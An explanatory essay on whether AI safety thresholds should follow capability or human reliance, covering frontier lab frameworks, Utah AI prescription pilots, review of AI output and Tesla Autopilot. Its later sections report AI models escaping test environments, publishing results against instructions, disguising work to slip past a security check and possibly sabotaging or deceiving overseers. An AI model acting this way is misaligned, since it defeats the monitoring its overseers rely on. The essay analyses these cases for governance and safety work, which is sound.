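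The hospital could copy the design by sorting a random half of a year's letters by hand and the other half with the system and a clerk. On the earlier figures, about 150 patients would come to harm in the hand-sorted half, compared with 5 in the other half if the clerk read every letter and 25 if the clerk skimmed. Either result would justify the switch. But patients would come to harm before the managers learned that the clerk was skimming, whereas with planted mistakes the managers could find out without hurting anyone.

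### How these trials mislead

People tend to work more carefully when they know someone is watching. Secret tests would damage the clerks' trust if they found out, so the hospital should tell them that it plants mistakes, but not when or how many. After the trial, it can check the logs for a drop in reading times.

Frequent errors also make people more watchful. Half of the cases in the physician trial's flawed group contained an error, and 30% of the later suggestions in the radiologists' study were wrong, compared with one mark in 447 in the clerk's slow queue. A 75-minute trial also cannot reproduce the habits that people form over months of seeing correct marks.

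All three problems make human review look better than it will be in routine use. The hospital should therefore expect reviewers to accept wrong outputs at least as often in routine use as they do in a short, announced trial with frequent errors.

These trials can also make it look worse because the physicians couldn't examine a patient, order a test or come back to the case the next day. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on such tools comes from written cases or structured tasks like these. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians in real consultations copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's material from the notes of those who had not.

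That result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence about rare mistakes, because nobody planted errors in that trial and two sets of notes can look alike on average even if a few dangerous suggestions were accepted.

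## Checking whether frontier labs' thresholds follow reliance or capability

A hospital that rents its AI model can test it on old referral letters and plant mistakes in its clerks' queue. But only the developer can investigate whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, or how closely its own engineers check the model's work. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, publish frameworks that set out which findings oblige them to add safeguards or gather more evidence.

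Readers can tell whether such a framework follows reliance by checking what triggers its stronger requirements, whether heavier use changes the evidence required, and whether the lab has bound itself to comply. For most labs, the trigger is capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. NVIDIA's policy, which was not among the nine, came closer to the reliance rule because its risk categories also depend on a model's intended use and level of autonomy.

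Lawmakers have mostly followed the labs in basing thresholds on capability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain how it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law takes some account of use, since the developer must also explain how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has companies that sign it define levels of risk by capability and lets them add other suitable measures, so they can add a usage threshold but can't use one in place of a capability threshold.

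### Anthropic's row for systems that people rely on heavily

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the reliance rule. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists four dangers in a table. The first column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", although the text introducing the table calls every threshold a capability threshold. Two rows cover helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and a third covers automated research. The remaining row, on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that are "highly relied on".

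For a system to fall in this row, people must rely on it heavily, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The hypothetical hospital's triage system wouldn't qualify even if nobody read the letters, because it can only mark them. A far more capable model wouldn't qualify either if nobody used it.

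Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, where a model could influence how the company trains later models and what evidence it sees about their safety. The row may later apply to systems in governments. As at the hospital, the danger grows with the amount of work that nobody checks. But while the hospital worries that its clerks will pass on the system's mistakes, an AI company also has to worry about what a model could do on purpose if nobody is looking.

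The policy doesn't define "highly relied on" with a number. A company could measure reliance by the share of code changes that staff accept without reading, or the share of safety tests that AI systems run and grade. Without such a measure, the company itself decides when reliance has become high.

Anthropic recommends more demanding evidence as the risk of sabotage gets harder to rule out. When sabotage is barely plausible, a developer can argue fairly simply that its models lack the ability. Later, the argument will probably have to combine several kinds of evidence. The developer might restrict what each system can access, review the code it writes and monitor what it does. The developer might also present tests showing that the system couldn't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people.

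Reliance therefore helps decide whether a system belongs in the row, but the row has no further thresholds for heavier reliance. A company whose models go from writing half of its code to nearly all of it doesn't cross a second threshold. It may still have to produce more evidence, because sabotage is harder to rule out when people read a smaller share of the code.

### What Anthropic has committed itself to

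The table has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safety argument against sabotage is in the industry column, which Anthropic says it can't commit to "unilaterally and unconditionally". For this row, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it.

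Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. This is a serious argument about when to stop development, but it is a weaker reason for a company to avoid committing to an argument about internal sabotage, because competitors' carelessness doesn't make its own code harder to check.

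An appendix makes firmer promises. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's fall short of theirs. But the policy defines "highly capable" by the row on automated research, so a model can be heavily relied on, with access to everything in the company, without triggering either promise.

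Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was previously firmer about safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had based important decisions on.

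However, version 2.2 tied evidence about misalignment to capability. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that a model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 would need an affirmative case identifying its main misalignment risks and showing how the company had reduced them. The threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, whether or not anyone used the model for research. Version 3.4's trigger fits the danger better, since a model needs an opportunity for sabotage as well as the ability, but meeting it leads only to a recommendation.

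Anthropic attaches a commitment to one usage threshold. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and some that only its staff can use, including any it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Heavy internal use of this kind therefore obliges Anthropic to publish evidence even if it never sells the model. The commitment requires Anthropic to report the risk but not to reduce it below a stated level.

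Anthropic can also change the policy, and it issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, each of which needed board approval. It has promised to log every change and to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its procedures. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to treat such thresholds as guidance, finding a way around one if a model crosses it harmlessly and acting on a plainly dangerous model even if it has crossed none. If so, labs may make sensible decisions, but outsiders can't predict those decisions from the document.

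### A research threshold that can miss heavy reliance

The row on automated research combines capability with the effects of use. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

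Anthropic counts AI progress as having doubled in speed if one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal pace. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI development nine times as effective each year, a doubling would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

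Anthropic reaches the threshold only if progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Suppose progress stays at a factor of nine a year, but would have slowed to a factor of three if people had worked alone. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because at a factor of three a year it would take two years to reach a factor of nine. The company depends on its models for half of its progress, but it hasn't reached the threshold because the overall pace is the same as before.

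In July 2026, Anthropic added that constant or slowing progress wouldn't meet its threshold, no matter how much slower that progress would have been without AI. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of reliance, because a company can come to depend on AI for most of its research just to maintain its usual pace.

Even acceleration is hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected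 to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But they leave some doubt about the promises in the appendix, which depend on a highly capable model. The company has reached the threshold but has not named a model that reached it, so the strictest parts of the policy could arguably remain inactive until it names one.

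### What the Risk Reports reveal about internal reliance

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. The August report describes the company's heavy reliance on Claude. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

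*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have had ten minutes to check each hour of agent work. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so some of the checking now depends on software too.

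These figures describe actual reliance, which makes them more useful than a statement that engineers review the code. But they don't show how many of the agents' mistakes the engineers accept. A lab could measure that as the hospital does, by planting faulty changes among the ordinary ones and counting how many the engineers accept.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately. It describes catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as less likely in external use than in internal use. This makes sense even though Claude has far more external users than internal ones, because an agent in Anthropic's research department may be able to alter the training of the next model, while a customer's agent can damage the customer's files. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to this danger, and a threshold based on sales or traffic would miss it.

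Anthropic's Model 2 shows why internal use needs its own trigger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best released model and that the company did not plan to release it. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the policy required evidence only before a public release, it would have required none for Model 2, the model best suited to doing the company's research.

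In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had rated the overall risk for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low, though higher than for previous models. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not to staff relying on the models more. Reliance determines how much damage an unexpected behaviour could do, so it would be useful to see how the rating changes as agents take on more work.

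The report covers a narrower danger than overreliance in general. thezvi notes that its misalignment scenario excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Suppose an agent's program for grading safety tests accidentally counts unreadable answers as safe, and an engineer approves the program without reading it. The company could then release a dangerous model. The row for heavily relied-on systems doesn't cover this mistake because nobody committed sabotage, but the expected-harm formula does describe this kind of error.

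thezvi argues that this kind of accident deserves more attention, because recent incidents at OpenAI mostly involved incidental damage, including to the process of training models. The blogger also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble in time. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

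Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November so that safety measures could catch up. Such a pause protects the public from flaws in the new models but does not by itself reduce how much the company's own staff rely on them.

### When AI systems produce the safety evidence

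Heavy reliance inside a lab can also weaken the evidence meant to justify it. AI systems may design the safety tests, run them, grade the answers and summarise the results for decision-makers. In its row on automated research, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be good at deceiving people. It recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect".

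A clerk would have a similar problem if they checked an AI system's marks by asking the same system whether they were right. As with OpenAI's deployment forecasts, a larger test can't reveal what the grading model misses or hides.

Anthropic's warning appears in the industry column, so it is a recommendation the company doesn't promise to follow alone. Its own plan for this row includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. People could hardly read all the logs from so many agents, but the plan makes the company depend on AI to find problems with AI.

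The August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. According to thezvi, Claude warned that a company that knows what it will measure may end up managing the measurement. A criticism like this is useful because a person can look up the passage and decide whether it is right. Claude's approval would be much less useful, because a model with something to hide would presumably approve too.

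A lab can reduce the circularity by having people grade a random sample of the answers and planting known problems in the logs to see how many the monitoring finds. It can use a different model as the grader, although models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. It can also bring in outsiders, but their independence depends on what they get to see.

METR's two reviews of the August report illustrate the difference. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, reviewers who see only a company's report can't tell whether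 the underlying measurements are right, though they can find weak arguments in it.

For the review of automated research, METR received extensive non-public data and reached a conclusion that differed from Anthropic's on an important point. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further and give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. He describes Anthropic's own steps as voluntary and wants legislation to require embedded evaluators and risk assessments.

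Anthropic has also begun to publish measures of the share of its AI research done by AI and of how well people oversee its agents. If it continues, outsiders can compare the two over time. If AI's share of the research rose while oversight stayed the same, that would be a good reason to ask for more evidence, even if no new model had appeared.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) around Critical Capability Levels. The preceding version, as quoted by METR, defines these as levels of ability at which, without countermeasures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company works out the main ways a model could cause such harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. The framework has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

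Google DeepMind's thresholds differ most clearly from Anthropic's on misalignment. Version 3.0 defines Google DeepMind's misalignment levels by whether a model can reason about its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. A model can reach these levels without anyone relying on it, so Google DeepMind can run its tests before giving the model any important work, whereas Anthropic's row may not apply until staff already depend on the model. However, two models with the same abilities reach the same level even if one answers questions in a laboratory and the other manages the training of its successor.

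The framework also accounts for use in other ways. The company considers the scope of a deployment, among other things, and singles out "high-risk internal deployments" for attention. The attention to internal deployments comes closer to a reliance rule, because it covers models that can be dangerous without any customers. But reliance is only one reason a deployment can be high-risk, as when nobody checks the model's work. The model may also be very capable or have access to valuable systems.

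A model reaches one of the research levels if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but this one also depends on how the model has been used, so testing an unused model could not establish it. If two companies had the same model and only one used it for research, only that company's copy could reach the level.

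A threshold of this kind is less likely to raise a false alarm than a prediction from test scores, because it is crossed only after the effect has occurred, but it also gives little warning. By the time the company can show that progress has accelerated, its researchers have organised their work around the model, and restricting it will disrupt that work. Like Anthropic's version, the threshold can also miss heavy reliance, since a company could rely on AI for most of its research without going any faster than before.

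Google DeepMind's framework therefore follows capability, with some allowance for how the company uses a model. According to METR, the company, like the other two labs, has set conditions under which it would halt deployment. It wrote these conditions into its own policy and can revise them, but where a law such as California's applies, it must comply with what it has published.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its tests for emotional reliance

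The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, depends even more on capability. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the High threshold if its abilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if they create an unprecedented kind of threat. These thresholds may have changed in a later version.

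OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, so the decision to deploy affects when they are due. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This is sensible for a model that could help to create a new biological weapon, because someone could steal the model and use it even if OpenAI never deployed it.

OpenAI's self-improvement category takes some account of use. OpenAI treats a model as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it has made it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. The second test measures an effect of using the model, much like Google DeepMind's research level. All three labs consider how AI is used when they assess the speed of AI research, but none of them measures how much of the work people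 check.

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose 1,000 hospitals used the same triage model and their clerks skimmed the letters. On the earlier figures, 50 patients would come to harm at each hospital every year, or 50,000 in total. If only a tenth of these injuries were grave, that would still be 5,000 people, enough to meet the definition. But OpenAI tracks a risk only if its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Delayed appointments harm people gradually, and each hospital could fix the problem by hiring more clerks, so OpenAI probably would not track this risk.

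OpenAI's framework also says that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. To the extent that OpenAI uses its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law, the law requires it to follow what it has published, but doesn't require it to adopt a usage threshold. OpenAI can act without a threshold, as it did in 2026 when it paused a model that its own staff were using.

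Elsewhere in its safety work, OpenAI does address a kind of reliance. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for new models. This differs from relying on a model by acting on its output. The concern is that a user becomes so attached to ChatGPT that their relationships, well-being or obligations suffer. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

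The test consists of difficult conversations in which a user shows signs of such attachment, and a grader decides whether the model responds as OpenAI wants, for example by encouraging contact with other people. On more than 1,000 of these conversations, OpenAI's automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 compliant 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. These scores measure only what the model writes, and finding out whether users became less dependent would require following them over time.

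Emotional reliance is outside the framework's catastrophic-risk thresholds, so a bad result on the test for it doesn't make a model High or Critical. The test is part of the baseline for every release, so the evidence doesn't grow with the number of attached users either. But the test does show that a developer can check for one harmful form of dependence before release. OpenAI could build a similar test for overreliance on medical or legal advice, in which the model gives a wrong answer and researchers count how many people act on it.

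### The three frameworks side by side

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger requirements? | Mostly capability. For sabotage, heavy reliance combined with access and moderate ability | Critical Capability Levels | High and Critical capability thresholds |
| Where does use count? | "Highly relied on" systems, large-scale autonomous research, and faster AI progress | Scope of deployment, high-risk internal deployments, and faster AI progress | Timing of safeguards for High models, and faster AI progress |
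| Does heavier use change the evidence? | Yes, for sabotage and for what a Risk Report must cover | To some extent, mainly for internal deployments and research | Hardly, outside self-improvement |
| Is it binding? | Publishing Risk Reports is a commitment, but the industry-wide safety arguments are recommendations | Company policy that it can revise | Company policy that it can revise, or relax if a competitor lacks safeguards |
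| Verdict | Partly follows reliance | Follows capability, with some allowance for use | Follows capability |

None of the three labs asks for more evidence when customers rely more heavily on ordinary answers. Anthropic deals with some of those uses in a separate document, its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance and adds controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. These rules depend on the kind of use, but they govern what customers may do with Claude and don't require Anthropic to pass tests before more hospitals depend on it.

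### Whether capability is the right trigger

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a lab can apply them before anyone has used a model. It can test a new model on difficult laboratory problems next week, but it can't observe how doctors will use the model a year from now. A lab also can't lower a model's measured capability by promising that people will check its output. Capability thresholds also suit the risk of misuse, because someone who steals a model can remove the developer's limits on its use.

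The argument has become weaker for research because models now do well on the tests. For the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning they no longer separated adequate models from better ones. Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who knew the model well but also operated it and worked for the company that wanted to deploy it.

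That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a good response to a test that had stopped working. The difficulty also shows that a capability threshold is not always easier to apply than a usage threshold, because a company can more easily count the code changes that nobody reads than decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

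The main criticism of capability thresholds is that they don't cover ordinary mistakes in heavily used systems. A triage model that is useless for making weapons and incapable of sabotage could still harm thousands of patients. Defenders can reply that hospitals and medical regulators should be responsible for checking such systems, and this is right for most of the evidence required.

But no single hospital can see the total number of delayed patients. Each sees a few a week and may put them down to chance. If a model overlooks weight loss in long letters, it does so at all 1,000 hospitals, and an update can introduce this fault at all of them on the same day. The developer could set a usage threshold at this scale and test the model on referral letters before each update. The EU's code already allows such a threshold alongside the capability levels.

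## Increasing reliance in stages and testing again when use changes

Staged deployment lets an organisation collect evidence from routine use while little depends on the AI system. At first, people check everything the system does, and the organisation reduces the checking only as far as the results support.

The hypothetical hospital could start by having nurses sort every letter without seeing the system's marks. The hospital would act on the nurses' decisions, and a specialist would settle the cases where the system's marks differed from them, along with a sample of the others in case both were wrong. At 400 letters a day, the hospital would have 3,000 comparisons after eight working days. If the system made no mistakes in them, it would meet the 0.1% error limit that applies when nobody checks.

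The system in the earlier examples gets 1% of letters wrong. It would make about four mistakes a day, so the hospital would find out in the first week that it can't let the system work alone. Staging is only useful if the managers are willing to stay at the first stage after a result like this.

The hospital can also relax checking for some letters and keep it for others. Suppose a later model gets 0.05% of short letters wrong and 0.5% of long ones. If nobody reads the year's 90,000 short letters, and clerks who miss 10% of mistakes read the 10,000 long ones, about five patients a year would come to harm, half the number the hospital will tolerate. To justify this, the hospital would need to test the model on about 2,800 short letters and find no mistakes, or run a larger test that allows a few.

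Each stage has to provide the evidence for moving to the next, because looser checking produces less evidence. Before launch, the hospital should therefore decide what counts as a mistake, what results would allow a move to the next stage, what would require a return to an earlier one, and who decides whether to move.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to adults, covers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. The system can choose only from a preapproved set of treatments.

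The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sets out the state's terms and suspends certain licensing rules for 12 months. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's own account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
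|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | The AI system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ABC News describes monthly reviews of a 10% sample in the third stage, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample.

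By the zero-failure formula, 100 cases without an error would show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 error-free cases, the bound falls to about 0.6%. A 3% error rate would mean that 12 of the next 400 patients got an unsuitable cream. Most of them would have irritated skin or some weeks of useless treatment, and a physician would look at each case soon afterwards. That seems a reasonable risk to take in order to learn more.

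The same numbers offer little protection against rare, serious mistakes. If the system mistook a skin cancer for acne once in 5,000 cases, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing this among 500 patients. Most of the protection against such harm comes from limits on what the system may treat and prescribe, and from the physician whom patients can message through the app. At the hospital, 500 error-free letters would be enough only if clerks had been shown to accept no more than about 17% of the system's mistakes.

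To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. A system that disagrees with physicians in 5 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%, and one that disagrees in 25 of 500 could have a rate of about 7%. The company says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the true figure is 96%, the system has about an 80% chance of passing a test of 100 cases. If it is 92%, the chance is still 18%.

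Physicians may disagree with a prescription that isn't wrong, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams, and they may agree with one that is. The physicians in stage one are approving a choice the system has already made, and earlier trials found that wrong advice misleads trained doctors. Suppose 10 of the first 100 prescriptions are unsuitable and the physicians approve six of them. The agreement rate would be 96%, and the system would pass. Nolla could check for this by having physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before they see the system's.

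### What counts as agreement

In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company was still in the first phase after seven months.

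In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information before approving, a second one reviewed the case. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the figure is 97%. Doctronic would pass Nolla's 95% test only under this broader definition.

The second figure could only be higher than the first, because nobody reviewed the renewals that the first physician had approved. A fairer check would also send a random sample of those approved renewals to another physician. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

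The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to a clinician. Physicians thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders says the company can tune the system to approve more. That may well be better for patients, but the newly approved cases would be ones the system used to pass on, so the 91% figure doesn't cover them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has stricter requirements for psychiatric drugs. A third company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewal requests, which a physician reviews before they go to the pharmacy, and then more than 99% on the next 1,000. Its system must also hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

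Asking for more evidence here than for acne creams makes sense, because a wrong renewal can do more harm. But physicians may not agree with each other often enough to meet a 99% target. In Doctronic's data, the second physician overruled the first in most of the disputed cases, which implies that the two differed on about 6% of recommended renewals. If reviewers disagree this often, a faultless system could miss the target, or the reviewers could learn to approve whatever they see. The state would do better to have independent physicians grade each disagreement by how much harm it could cause, and to set a strict limit only for the harmful ones.

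### Who decides, and what forces a step back

A company that wants to expand shouldn't be the one to decide whether the results it collected are good enough. In Utah, the state has a say at every stage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI office can't make an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* explains that before a pilot starts, the office brings in outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience and tries to make a demonstration version fail.

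In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, but the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and Nolla worked with the board before its own launch. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and she asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

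Liability also gives a company some reason to be careful. Nolla's agreement bars it from disclaiming legal responsibility for harm in its terms of service. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and patients who never learn that their prescription was wrong won't sue.

A plan for increasing reliance should give equal attention to when to reduce it. The hospital could return to full checking whenever a single patient is seriously harmed or the sampled error rate rises above a set level. The error-rate rule works only if the sample is large enough. Suppose an update raises the error rate of an app like Nolla's from 0.5% to 3%. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If it issues 200, the sample contains only 20 prescriptions and the chance falls to 46%. Checking a fixed number of cases each month is therefore safer than checking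 a fixed percentage, at least while a pilot is small.

### OpenAI pauses a model its staff were using

In 2026, OpenAI had to take such a step back. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

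The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it got past the barriers around its test environment and published results. The benchmark it was working on called for publication, but it had instructions to share the results only inside the company. In another case, it disguised part of its work so that an automatic security check would not block it.

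OpenAI had designed many of its safeguards to judge one action at a time, which works poorly for long tasks, partly because more actions mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously unwanted and that actions are independent. A task of ten actions then has about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one unwanted action, while a task of 5,000 actions has about a 39% chance. A model can therefore pass a test on short tasks and still be unsafe to leave alone for a day. The calculation is also optimistic because it ignores how actions combine. In OpenAI's example, the steps looked acceptable separately and only their combination was objectionable. Tests of agents that do long tasks should therefore judge each task as a whole.

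OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained the new model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user reviews it. OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

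The first stage worked as intended here, because the failures were discovered while few people depended on the model. The evidence for restoring access is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many situations it reran or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and replaying known failures can't reveal new ones. Limited access was sensible given this evidence, but wider access would not have been.

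In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) should continue without structured safety documentation. The first check would then come before anyone uses the model, which makes sense if a model can do damage during training.

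### Tesla's Autopilot

OpenAI could limit access to a small group and monitor those users, but Tesla sold its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to ordinary motorists. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, and Tesla tells drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over. By Tesla's description, reliance on Autopilot is modest because the driver supervises it at all times.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Most of the drivers whose crashes it analysed braked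 or steered too late or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

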